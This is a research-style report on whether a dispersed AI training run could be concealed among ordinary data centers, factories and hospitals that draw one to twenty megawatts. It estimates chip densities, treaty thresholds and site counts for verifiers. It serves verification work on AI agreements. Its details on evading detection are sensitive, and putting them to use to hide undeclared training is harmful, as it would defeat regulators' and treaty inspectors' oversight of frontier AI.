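# Hiding AI training among existing data center and commercial building loads

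## What a verifier would be looking for

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and the chips need electricity, cooling and a building. Much of the thinking about how governments could regulate AI starts from these physical needs. Proposals to license large training runs, or to limit or halt them by treaty, depend on a verifier (a regulator or treaty inspectorate) that looks for undeclared training.

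The largest training sites look easy to find. In ordinary, synchronous training, all chips compute in step and exchange results after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building or campus and connect them with very fast links. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest known AI site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. By its count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call such centralized computing an attractive lever for governance because it is easy to detect and few organizations control it.

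Low-communication training makes it easier to spread a single run across many sites. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps before the sites merge their changes. This cuts traffic between sites about 500-fold, so ordinary network links suffice. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. At the end of 2025, the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. Epoch considers frontier scale technically feasible but doubts that networks of volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. That doubt applies less to a company or state that already owns the chips. Kryś and colleagues call this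 case, in which one party coordinates many sites, "distributed" training, and reserve "decentralized" for community projects with no central coordinator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes compute governance as founded on the premise that frontier training is physically detectable, and warns that this detectability could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

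A dispersed training run may not need many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example of a 100-day run that uses 10,000 MW across 23 sites. That run would be about a hundred times the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest at the time. Scaling the example down a hundredfold implies that a run of Grok 4's size would need about 100 MW, which could be split across five 20 MW sites or a hundred 1 MW sites, plus some extra capacity to make up for lost efficiency. Epoch sees little advantage in very small data centers, "except perhaps for concealing them".

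### From megawatts to chips

To estimate a site's number of chips from its electricity bill, a verifier has to convert energy into average power (one megawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 gigawatt-hours) and distinguish several quantities. The IT load is the power that the computers draw. Installed power is the maximum IT load the site is equipped to carry. Sites usually draw less than this, and Epoch finds that large AI data centers average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. Cooling and other building equipment use additional power, which is included in power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the use of its IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere.

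A site with 5 MW of installed power and a ratio of 1.4 needs a grid connection that can carry 7 MW. It would draw 4.2 to 5.6 MW on average, and the utility would bill it for about 37 to 49 gigawatt-hours a year without listing the chips and chillers separately.

AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate from Nvidia's data sheet that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so one megawatt of installed power can run roughly 770 of them, excluding cooling. Of the 1,300 watts per H100, the chip uses 700, and processors, memory, fans and power conversion use the rest. Real jobs draw less than the rated power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes about 80 percent of it,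 or one kilowatt per chip, so a measured IT load of one megawatt could conceal closer to 1,000 H100s.

Newer hardware does more computing with the same power. Epoch's 10,000 MW example assumes racks of Nvidia's GB200 generation, which implies about 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt of installed power, or about 930 per megawatt at the meter. Sites now in operation have similar densities. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, or just under 1,200 per megawatt. An incorrect figure of 2,000 can easily result from dividing a site's 8-bit total by the H100's 16-bit rate, which doubles the answer because chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

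Computing capacity per megawatt is still rising. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one Google site, estimates about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2026 and projects 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028.

| Installed power | H100 servers | GB200 racks | Google Omaha's projected 2028 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 770 | 1,250 | 2,300 |
| 5 MW | 3,850 | 6,250 | 11,500 |
| 20 MW | 15,400 | 25,000 | 46,000 |

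*Approximate number of H100-equivalents, before cooling.*

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and computing per megawatt also depends on the mix of chips (New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own chips, has only about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt). But the power needed for the same amount of computing is clearly falling. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents took 13 MW with H100s, takes 8 MW with GB200s, and would take little more than 4 MW at the ratio projected for Omaha. A verifier who searches only above a fixed number of megawatts will therefore miss more computing every year. However, Parshall notes that the most efficient designs need liquid cooling, which is specialized equipment and harder to pass off as ordinary air conditioning.

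### The thresholds in proposed agreements

The lowest proposed limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs above 10²².

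To enforce this, the draft requires states to register and monitor every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the total for 16 H100s). Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or share links faster than 25 gigabits per second. The memory limit was added later. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the first version left room for training across many small clusters, each below the registration threshold.

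The case for a limit of 16 H100s rests on training time, price and ease of enforcement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In 2025 they cost around $500,000, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

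All of this is far below one megawatt. By Parshall's estimate, 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 at the meter with cooling, as much as some twenty American households. A single GB200 rack is about eleven times the limit. A site with one megawatt of installed power is nearly fifty times the limit if it runs H100s and almost eighty times if it runs GB200s. On the draft's assumptions about speed, it would pass the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days with H100s or nine with GB200s. So an operator who spread a run over sites of one to twenty megawatts would be in open breach of the duty to register at every site, and would be relying on nobody noticing rather than on a gap in MIRI's definition. The draft sets authorities a demanding timetable, under which they must have clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring by the tenth day of the agreement and those above 100 by the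 hundredth.

Other proposals set higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and Anthony Aguirre at 10¹⁸, or roughly 1,000. A one-megawatt site full of H100s would fall just below Aguirre's threshold but would need a license if refitted with GB200s.

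### Two kinds of verifier

A verifier's view of a site depends on whose territory it is in. A national regulator has legal powers over sites in its own country. According to Scher and colleagues, the state can compel owners to report their clusters, demand sales records from chip distributors, interview the technicians who build data centers, and send in the police where it suspects concealment. It can also question colocation operators, which rent space, power and cooling to tenants who run their own computers.

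Most importantly, the regulator can get utility records. About 85 percent of commercial electricity meters in the United States, according to Parshall, record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, and American law protects businesses' data less strictly than households'. The regulator can use these records to see a customer's load profile, which is its power use over time, and to calculate its load factor, which is its average power use divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while a site that trains AI around the clock has one much closer to 1.

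Opinions differ on how useful electricity data would be to a regulator. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as somewhat useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, and as not useful for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. Parshall concludes that it can often expose clusters drawing only 25 kilowatts, at least when they are metered separately. Scher and colleagues write mainly about consumption so large that it needs its own transmission lines, whereas Parshall assumes that the state can analyze trusted readings from across the national grid. Sites of one to twenty megawatts, which hold 1,250 to 25,000 H100-equivalents on current hardware, fall largely in the range where the two assessments differ.

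A foreign verifier has much less information to work with. It may suspect the government itself of running the hidden project, in which case it also needs to check that government's registers and meter readings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can use satellites without anyone's permission, but needs access to airspace for aircraft and the cooperation of utilities for power records. In Epoch's public satellite work, analysts recognize an AI data center by its combination of external cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They estimate that their database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in December 2026, but concede that it could be missing many sites below 100 MW. An intelligence service can do better, though imagery becomes unreliable below about 10 MW.

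Besides imagery, a verifier could use informers, intercepted communications, news reports and suppliers' paperwork. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining such leads with inspections of suspect sites, but expect these methods to struggle to find well-hidden data centers with strong operational security. A treaty could give a foreign verifier access closer to a regulator's. Scher and colleagues think states would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. The data would still come from the party under suspicion, so inspectors would need an independent way to check it.

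### The search among innocent sites

Either verifier ends up with a list of possible hidden training sites. The candidate population is every site whose electricity use is the right size, whatever the power is used for. The base rate is the share of that population that is hidden training sites, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent sites that a test flags.

The base rate strongly affects how often inspections find a hidden site. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 candidate sites include 100 hidden ones, and that a test catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The test would also flag 495 innocent sites, so about five of every six inspections would be of a hospital, a factory or an ordinary server hall. If the same 100 hidden sites were among only 1,000 candidates, the test would flag 45 innocent sites, and most inspections would find a hidden site.

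A verifier needs to know how many other sites draw between one and twenty megawatts, and whether a training site differs from them, for example in how its power use varies over time or in the equipment in its racks. The verifier also needs to know how many inspectors it would take to check the sites that no test can rule out, and how much those checks would intrude on innocent businesses.

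## Registers and surveys: how many data centers draw one to twenty megawatts

The European Union has the best public evidence on how large data centers are, though no member state has been able to give the European Commission a complete count of those on its territory. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators to report each year the size and energy use of every data center with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power. German law sets the threshold at 300 kW.

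The first round of reports covered 2023 and brought in 770 sites. EY, a consultancy, analyzed them with two research institutes for the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the Publications Office of the EU published. It sorts the sites into five size classes:

| Installed power | Sites reporting | Share of sites with a stated size | Scaled to all 2,199 EU sites |
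|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 14% | 320 |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 20% | 440 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 27% | 580 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 31% | 680 |
| Above 10 MW | 55 | 8% | 170 |

*The first column of numbers is a count. The last is an extrapolation, explained below.*

The other 72 sites appear in none of the classes. Of the 698 that do, 402 have between 1 and 10 MW of installed power, so most reporting data centers are in the range where someone might hide a dispersed training run.

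The top class does not separate sites of 10 to 20 MW from larger ones, but the rest of the table gives a rough estimate of how many there are. The register has 272 sites above 2 MW and 55 above 10 MW, so raising the threshold fivefold cuts the count to about a fifth. If that pattern continues above 10 MW, about half of the 55 largest sites would be below 20 MW, which would put roughly 430 reporting sites between 1 and 20 MW. The true number must be between 402 and 457.

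Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden computing becomes harder to detect as facilities get smaller, partly because the number of candidate buildings grows. A verifier who lowered the search limit from 10 MW to 1 MW would have about eight times as many registered data centers to consider (457 instead of 55). Lowering it to 500 kW would add only another 140, but the register is least complete for small sites, so the real increase is probably larger.

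### Sites that did not report

The study team estimates that the EU has 2,199 data centers, so 35 percent of them reported. If the rest have the same mix of sizes, the EU has about 1,270 data centers between 1 and 10 MW (402 divided by 698, times 2,199) and about 1,350 between 1 and 20 MW.

That calculation depends on two assumptions, and there is little evidence for either. One is that sites of unknown size resemble the others. The team expected the gaps to be mainly among small enterprise data centers close to the 500 kW limit. If so, proportional scaling gives too high a figure. If the sites of unknown size were half as likely as the others to fall between 1 and 20 MW, the total would be about 890.

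Some gaps in the data have causes other than site size. Six member states supplied no usable data. Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and many operators sent their figures late or had trouble uploading them. Many colocation operators also lacked their tenants' figures or could not disclose them. As a result, the response rate was 73 percent in Germany and 50 percent in France, but 15 percent in Ireland and 7 percent in Sweden. Ireland and Sweden seem to have unusually large sites. Of the 22 there that reported a size, six (27 percent) were above 10 MW, compared with 8 percent across the EU.

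Scaling each country separately to account for this unevenness, then adding up the results, gives between 1,200 and 1,300 sites of 1 to 10 MW, depending on how one treats countries with few or no reports. The simple calculation gave 1,270, so differences in response between countries hardly affect the estimate for this size range. Differences in response between large and small operators within a country would change the total, but nobody has measured them.

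The other assumption is that 2,199 is the right total. The team took it mainly from Data Center Map, a commercial database in which operators voluntarily list their sites, and adjusted it where trade associations or other sources had better numbers. Cloudscene, another commercial database, lists 529 data centers in Germany, where the team estimated 456. Both databases exist largely to help customers find space to rent. A bank or manufacturer that runs a server hall for its own use has little reason to advertise it, so enterprise data centers are probably the largest omission. The total could also be too high, because the team found no source on how many of the 2,199 sites exceed 500 kW, and some may be too small to have to report.

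The team wrote to national associations and authorities that had sent little or nothing, but received only one reply, which contained ranges too broad to use. The directive's publication duty also exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense and civil protection. This matters little to a domestic regulator, who can ask the defense ministry, but the exempt sites may be the most interesting ones to a foreign verifier who suspects the government itself.

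The numbers are much smaller for a single country. Proportional scaling gives about 270 data centers of 1 to 20 MW in Germany, 180 in France, 100 each in Ireland and the Netherlands, and 30 in Denmark. The Irish and Danish figures are based on fewer than twenty reports each. Still, the estimates suggest that regulators in most member states would have dozens of data centers of this size, few enough to visit every one.

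### Installed power and electricity use

The size classes refer to installed power, whereas a verifier with utility records sees electricity use. In the register, median installed power is 1,287 kW and median electricity use was 7.98 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of 0.91 MW for the whole site, including cooling. Median use by IT equipment alone was 5.38 gigawatt-hours, or 0.61 MW. The typical site's computers therefore draw a little under half of its installed power. This ratio is rough, because the medians for size and energy use may come from different sites, but the German averages give a similar figure of 41 percent (1.2 MW of IT load and 2.9 MW of installed power).

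Epoch AI's figure for large AI data centers is 60 to 80 percent of installed power. A training site would therefore use more electricity than an ordinary data center with the same installed power, and its electricity bill would resemble that of a larger one. With 5 MW installed, for example, an ordinary site might have an IT load of 2.4 MW and an otherwise identical training site 3.5 MW. A verifier could use this difference only if it knew the installed power from a source other than the meter, such as a register of this kind.

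The lower draw of ordinary sites also reduces the number of candidates. If every site drew 71 percent of its installed power at the meter, as the medians imply, a site would need 1.4 MW of installed power to average 1 MW. Interpolation between the size classes suggests that about a quarter of the 402 sites between 1 and 10 MW have less than that. A search of electricity bills for average draws above 1 MW would miss them, as it would miss a lightly loaded training site.

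The register's average for installed power, 17 MW, is far above the median and almost certainly wrong. Even if all 643 sites in the four lower classes were at the top of their class, they would total only 2.7 gigawatts (GW). The 55 largest sites would then need to average 167 MW for the average of all 698 to reach 17 MW. But sites in the same data use an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, which is an average draw of 2.3 MW, less than a seventh of the supposed installed power. Germany's average of 2.9 MW makes the figure even less believable, because the rest of the EU would have to average about 28 MW to make up the difference.

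The most likely explanation is that a few operators entered numbers in the wrong unit. The study lists misread units among the probable causes of implausible entries, along with faulty measurements and typing errors. One lenient check fails a site only if the kilowatt-hours it used in the year are fewer than its installed kilowatts, meaning that a year's electricity could not have run its equipment at full power for one hour. Almost 3 percent of entries failed. A stricter check divides annual electricity use by installed power to get the equivalent number of hours at full load. For 183 sites the result was implausible, typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

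An entry in the wrong units can badly distort an average, but it moves only one site in a count by size class, so the size table is more reliable than the averages. Still, a verifier would calculate the hours at full load to check whether a site's declared equipment matches its electricity bill. Because so many honest operators fail that test by mistake, a mismatch would be weak evidence of concealment until the data improve.

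The register's 2026 release has 776 sites with 6.4 GW of installed power, an average of 8.2 MW, which is easier to believe. If the mix of sizes has not changed much, sites up to 10 MW account for at most 2.7 GW, and the larger ones average at least 67 MW, which is large but plausible for cloud companies' campuses. In this release, sites above 10 MW are about one in thirteen of the total but have more than half of the power.

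The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), a trade body, estimates that Europe had 14,784 MW of IT capacity in 2025, up from 10,539 MW in 2023, according to Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. The register's 6.4 GW is 43 percent of the 2025 figure, but the association also counts countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, whose operators don't have to report under the directive. EUDCA's annual survey, *State of European Data Centres 2026* (2026), attributes more than two-thirds of Europe's IT power to commercial colocation and the largest cloud companies. That leaves less than a third for enterprise data centers, the group that commercial databases are most likely to miss. Enterprise data centers could make up a much larger share of sites, because they tend to be smaller.

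### The register as a tool for verification

Besides size and energy use, operators have to report their location, owner, floor area, water use, the volume of data going in and out, and server capacity. Server capacity would be especially useful to a verifier, because a site full of AI chips has far more computing capacity than an ordinary one of the same power. But the study team concluded that the measure chosen for it may have been too vague and could not capture servers based on graphics processors, which run most AI training.

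Access to the data is also limited. The European Commission presents it in aggregate on an online dashboard, and even the study team received only selected indicators and the country of each site. An EU authority with full access could compare the register with utility records and look for customers that use a megawatt or more around the clock but haven't registered a data center. At the current response rate, that comparison would turn up about 900 ordinary data centers that had failed to report, along with all the factories and other large customers. A site's absence from the register will be useful evidence of concealment only when nearly all honest operators have reported.

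In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a common rating scheme. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the scheme would apply to each data center above 500 kW and lead to the first labels for individual sites in 2027. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (ManagEnergy, 2026). The labels would give outsiders their first official information about individual sites, and the standards would give regulators a reason to pursue operators who do not report. So far, though, the number of reporting sites has risen only from 770 to 776.

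More complete reporting would not reveal what a site computes. Operators fill in the forms themselves, and one who was training a model illegally could register the site as an ordinary colocation center and report its power and floor area accurately. The site would then be in the candidate population along with the other registered sites.

### The world

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) gives the most careful worldwide estimate. It estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, of which 335 to 1,325 are above 10 MW. The second range combines 110 to 225 sites above 100 MW with 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 MW. All of these ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals.

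These are one researcher's judgments, drawn mainly from existing literature and public data, with input from industry experts and a consultant's unfinished study. The underlying data come mostly from smaller companies and colocation businesses in the United States and Europe, and date from July 2023, before most of the recent construction for AI. Europe's IT capacity grew by 40 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to the trade association. The number of sites between 1 and 20 MW has probably grown more slowly, since Pilz and Heim already put the typical new data center at about 20 MW.

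Pilz and Heim do not give a figure for 1 to 20 MW. Applying the EU's size distribution to their 10,000 to 30,000 sites would put 6,200 to 18,500 of them in that range, but this is too high. The same calculation would put 790 to 2,400 sites above 10 MW, nearly twice Pilz and Heim's estimate. The EU register has too few small sites, as one would expect when most operators below 500 kW do not have to report. Applying its percentages to a population that starts at 0.1 MW therefore overstates the number of sites in every class above the smallest.

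Starting from the large sites avoids most of this problem. Pilz and Heim include cooling in a site's 10 MW. Registered sites above 10 MW have an average power usage effectiveness of 1.21, so 10 MW in total corresponds to about 8.3 MW of IT equipment. Roughly 67 registered sites should exceed that level, compared with 430 between 1 and 20 MW, or 6.4 for each large site. Multiplying Pilz and Heim's 335 to 1,325 large sites by 6.4 gives about 2,100 to 8,500 data centers of 1 to 20 MW worldwide.

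The main weakness of this method is that the ratio varies by country. For every site above 10 MW of installed power, the register lists 27 sites between 1 and 10 MW in the Netherlands, 23 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 5 in France and about 3 in Ireland. The Dutch and Spanish ratios are unreliable because each depends on a single large site. Ireland's low ratio is consistent with its many large cloud data centers, and a similar country would have about half as many mid-sized sites as the EU average suggests.

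European figures provide a partial check on the result. Pilz and Heim think about a quarter of the world's data centers are in Europe, which by the same method would mean 540 to 2,100 European sites of 1 to 20 MW. The register-based estimate for the EU alone, 890 to 1,350, falls inside that range. Both estimates use the register's size distribution, so their agreement supports Pilz and Heim's count of large sites more than it supports the ratio.

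### The United States

The United States has more data centers than any other country but no public register of them. If it has a third of the world's total, as Pilz and Heim think likely, the method used for the world gives 700 to 2,800 sites of 1 to 20 MW. American capacity may be more concentrated in very large sites than Europe's, and using Ireland's ratio would lower the bottom of the range to about 350.

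The standard official source, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), was meant to estimate electricity use, not to list buildings. The report, which Congress requested from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. It uses shipment data to estimate how many servers, storage drives and network switches are in use, multiplies each count by the power one device draws, and adds cooling. It divides the servers among types of data center because a company's own server room and a large cloud hall differ in how they cool their equipment and how heavily they use it.

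This method counts servers, so a verifier can use it to find how much electricity a type of data center uses, but not whether a thousand buildings or ten thousand share that use. The shipment data come from market research firms, and Shehabi and colleagues say the lack of direct energy data "significantly limits the analysis".

The national total for data center electricity use does not narrow the range of 350 to 2,800 sites. Annual use of 176 terawatt-hours is an average of 20 GW. At 50 percent utilization, which the study assumes when it converts future energy use into capacity, American data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2023. If sites between 1 and 20 MW average 3.5 MW of installed power, as the European distribution suggests, and need 40 percent more for cooling and other equipment, then 2,800 of them would take up about a third of the 40 GW and 350 would take up 4 percent,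 both of which are possible.

The upper part of the range also includes some hyperscale data centers, which belong to the largest cloud companies. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reports that the median American hyperscale data center uses 209 gigawatt-hours a year, and the middle half use between 128 and 290. The median is equivalent to a constant draw of 24 MW, and the lower quartile to 15 MW, so between a quarter and a half of these facilities average less than 20 MW.

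Commercial databases list individual sites, but their totals for the United States run from several hundred to more than 4,000. Much of the difference comes from what each one counts. A campus with six buildings can be one entry or six, and a rented hall inside an office tower may or may not have its own. Some databases list only the hyperscale companies' sites, others list only businesses that rent out space, and some include unbuilt projects. Listings often depend on operators' cooperation, as with Data Center Map in Europe. Even the highest totals probably miss some small sites, since Pilz and Heim's world estimate would imply 3,300 to 10,000 American data centers above 0.1 MW if a third of the world's were in the United States.

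The databases with good power data are private, and their owners restrict how the data can be used. The hyperscale study could report only medians and ranges because its data agreement forbids identifying any facility. A regulator could presumably buy or demand the same data and start with a better list than the public has, but that list would still be biased toward operators who want customers to find them.

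The US government began collecting its own data in March 2026, when the Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three pilot surveys of data centers, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA identified 196 companies that run data centers in these places and asked each to report on at least one. The questions cover electricity consumption, energy sources, and site and server characteristics. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA said that answers are voluntary and that it defines a data center broadly, as a dedicated building or a delineated part of one.

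The 196 companies have 1,066 data centers in the three regions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that credits the *Midland Reporter-Telegram*. If that is right, national totals in the hundreds cannot include every data center. If every company answered the pilot surveys for one site, the EIA would have data on 18 percent of the sites in the three regions, and the companies would have chosen which ones. That sample would be enough to test a questionnaire, but not to estimate how data center sizes are distributed.

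A compulsory survey would be far more useful. The EIA told senators that it planned one after the pilots ended, which it expected to happen by September 30, 2026, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners but stopped after two companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The miners called the survey rushed and invasive. The agency plans to put the data center survey through the ordinary procedure of public notice and comment, which is slower but harder to attack on those grounds.

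### China and the combined ranges

For China there is little beyond Pilz and Heim's rough guess that it has 20 percent of the world's data centers. If that is right, the same method gives 430 to 1,700 sites of 1 to 20 MW. But Pilz and Heim warn that their findings probably do not fully apply to the Chinese market, and the ratio of mid-sized to large sites comes entirely from European data. A treaty verifier would need a much better figure, since China is one of the two countries whose compliance would matter most.

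The estimates suggest that a dispersed run's sites would be among thousands of data centers of similar size, but only if the verifier has to search the whole world. A national regulator in Europe would deal with a few hundred at most, and usually fewer than a hundred. In the first section's example, a run of Grok 4's size could fit into a hundred 1 MW sites. That number is equivalent to 1 to 5 percent of the world's data centers in this range, but to more than a third of Germany's estimated 270.

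| Region | Counted, 1–10 MW | Inferred, 1–20 MW | Basis of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 402 | 890–1,350 | Register, scaled to 2,199 sites |
| Germany | 178 | 230–310 | Register, scaled to 456 or 529 sites |
| United States | No public count | 350–2,800 | Pilz and Heim's large sites, with Irish or EU ratio |
| China | No public count | 430–1,700 | Pilz and Heim's large sites, with EU ratio |
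| World | No public count | 2,100–8,500 | Pilz and Heim's large sites, with EU ratio |

*The lower figures for the EU and Germany assume that sites of unknown size are half as likely as the others to fall in the range. The last three rows reflect the industry as it was in 2023.*

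## Utility and energy statistics: factories, hospitals, crypto mines and other large customers

Data centers are a small minority of the electricity customers that draw one to twenty megawatts. Factories, hospitals, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines draw as much, and a verifier working from utility records will see all of them. Scaling up figures from the Chicago area suggests that the United States has roughly 25,000 customers of this size, at least nine times its estimated number of data centers. Perhaps a quarter of these customers have the flat, round-the-clock load that a training site would have.

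### A count from Illinois

The Illinois Commerce Commission's *Office of Retail Market Development 2025 Annual Report* (2025) groups the business customers of ComEd, the Chicago area's electric utility, by peak demand, including a class for those above 1 MW. It gives the amount of electricity each class buys from competing suppliers instead of ComEd, but not the number of customers in each class. However, an odd jump in its percentages lets readers work out how much electricity the largest customers use.

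Between May 2020 and May 2021, the competitors' share of sales to customers above 1 MW rose from 58 to 97 percent, after an equal fall the year before. Their share of sales to smaller businesses hardly changed, but their share of all business sales rose 18 points, from 65 to 83 percent. Customers above 1 MW must therefore use about 46 percent of all business electricity, because a 39-point rise in sales to them raised the total by 18 points (18 divided by 39). Since the percentages are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 42 to 50 percent, and the pandemic may have temporarily distorted the split between large and small customers.

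In May 2025, ComEd's business customers bought 2.83 billion kilowatt-hours from competing suppliers. That was 81 percent of their electricity use, so they used about 3.49 billion kilowatt-hours in total. If the largest class still uses 46 percent of that total, its customers together draw 2,160 MW on average.

Converting that power into a number of customers requires an assumption about how their sizes vary. In the EU's data center register, raising the size threshold fivefold cut the count to about a fifth. Suppose the number of ComEd customers above a given size is likewise inversely proportional to that size, with average draws from 0.5 MW (a peak of 1 MW at a load factor of 0.5) up to 100 MW. Each doubling of size then contains the same total power, so customers between 1 and 20 MW use ln 20 / ln 200, or 57 percent, of the 2,160 MW. At an average of 3.2 MW each, there would be about 390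 of them. If the count falls more gently or more steeply with size (an exponent of 0.7 or 1.3 instead of 1), the result is about 250 or 500.

All ComEd customers, including households, used about 5.1 terawatt-hours that month. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) puts national demand at 3,900 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 325 a month, which is 63 times as much. If the rest of the country has the same mix of customers, about 25,000 customers nationwide (range 16,000 to 32,000) average between 1 and 20 MW. Together they would use about a sixth of the country's electricity, which is plausible. However, the estimate is based on one utility, whose territory probably has proportionally more offices and fewer paper mills than the country as a whole.

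The Illinois method gives about 8,000 US customers above 3 MW, and a rough check using Ontario data gives a similar number. An Ontario program lets large customers lower their bills by using less grid power at times of peak demand. In 2016 it was open only to customers in certain industries with an average hourly demand above 3 MW. More than 300 businesses were in it, according to JD Supra, a website for legal commentary. Ontario uses roughly 140 terawatt-hours a year, so the same number of customers per terawatt-hour would give the United States more than 8,000. The true US number may well be higher, because the Ontario figure leaves out hospitals, offices and eligible factories that did not join.

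Either way, the number of customers falls quickly as size increases. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a site drawing a continuous 100 kilowatts would be among millions of mid-size American commercial customers. That number is too high if those customers must also average 100 kilowatts. The country draws about 450,000 megawatts on average, enough for 4.5 million such customers if homes and heavy industry used nothing. Extending the Illinois estimate down to 100 kilowatts gives about 250,000 customers.

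### Which buildings and plants reach a megawatt

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a hidden 10 MW site to appear in the records alongside crypto mines, smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. For a 1 MW site, they name large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. They do not give typical loads, but simple arithmetic shows which of these belong in the range.

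| Type of site | Assumed electricity use | Size at which it averages 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 30 kWh per square foot a year | 290,000 square feet |
| Office or hotel | 15 kWh per square foot a year | 580,000 square feet |
| Supermarket | 50 kWh per square foot a year | 175,000 square feet |
| Cold store | 25 kWh per square foot a year | 350,000 square feet |
| Paper mill | 1,000 kWh per tonne | 8,800 tonnes a year |
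| Aluminum smelter | 14,000 kWh per tonne | 630 tonnes a year |

*The usage figures are round numbers assumed for illustration. Real sites vary widely.*

A big-city hospital easily exceeds 1 MW, but an office or hotel has to be exceptionally large to do so. A 50,000-square-foot supermarket averages only about 0.3 MW, so a search that starts at 1 MW should exclude most individual stores. It would probably also exclude all but the largest telephone exchanges.

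Factory loads span the whole range and extend beyond it. A paper mill that makes 100,000 tonnes a year would average about 11 MW. Aluminum smelters are too large to be confused with the sites of a dispersed run, since 20 MW would make only 12,500 tonnes a year, far less than a commercial smelter produces. Many chip plants are also too large, though older and smaller ones fall within the range. Chemical plants vary too much for their load to be inferred from the category.

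Two federal surveys cover these customers, but neither publishes a count by electrical load. The Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey samples buildings such as offices, shops and hospitals, and the Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey covers factories and reports energy use mainly by industry. The commercial survey counts buildings rather than utility accounts, so a university with forty buildings and one grid connection is forty small entries in the survey's population but a single 15 MW customer in the utility's records. The survey therefore undercounts customers that reach a megawatt, especially campuses.

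The commercial survey is more useful for its data on cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in the 2018 round, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 200,000 square feet had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. They estimate that 10 MW of AI chips would fit into about 2,000 square meters (21,500 square feet), so a row of cooling towers would be unusual beside a building that small. A 1 MW site can instead use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and mid-size offices. Only 3 percent of commercial buildings have central chillers, but they contain 19 percent of the floor space, so chillers are common among buildings large enough to use a megawatt.

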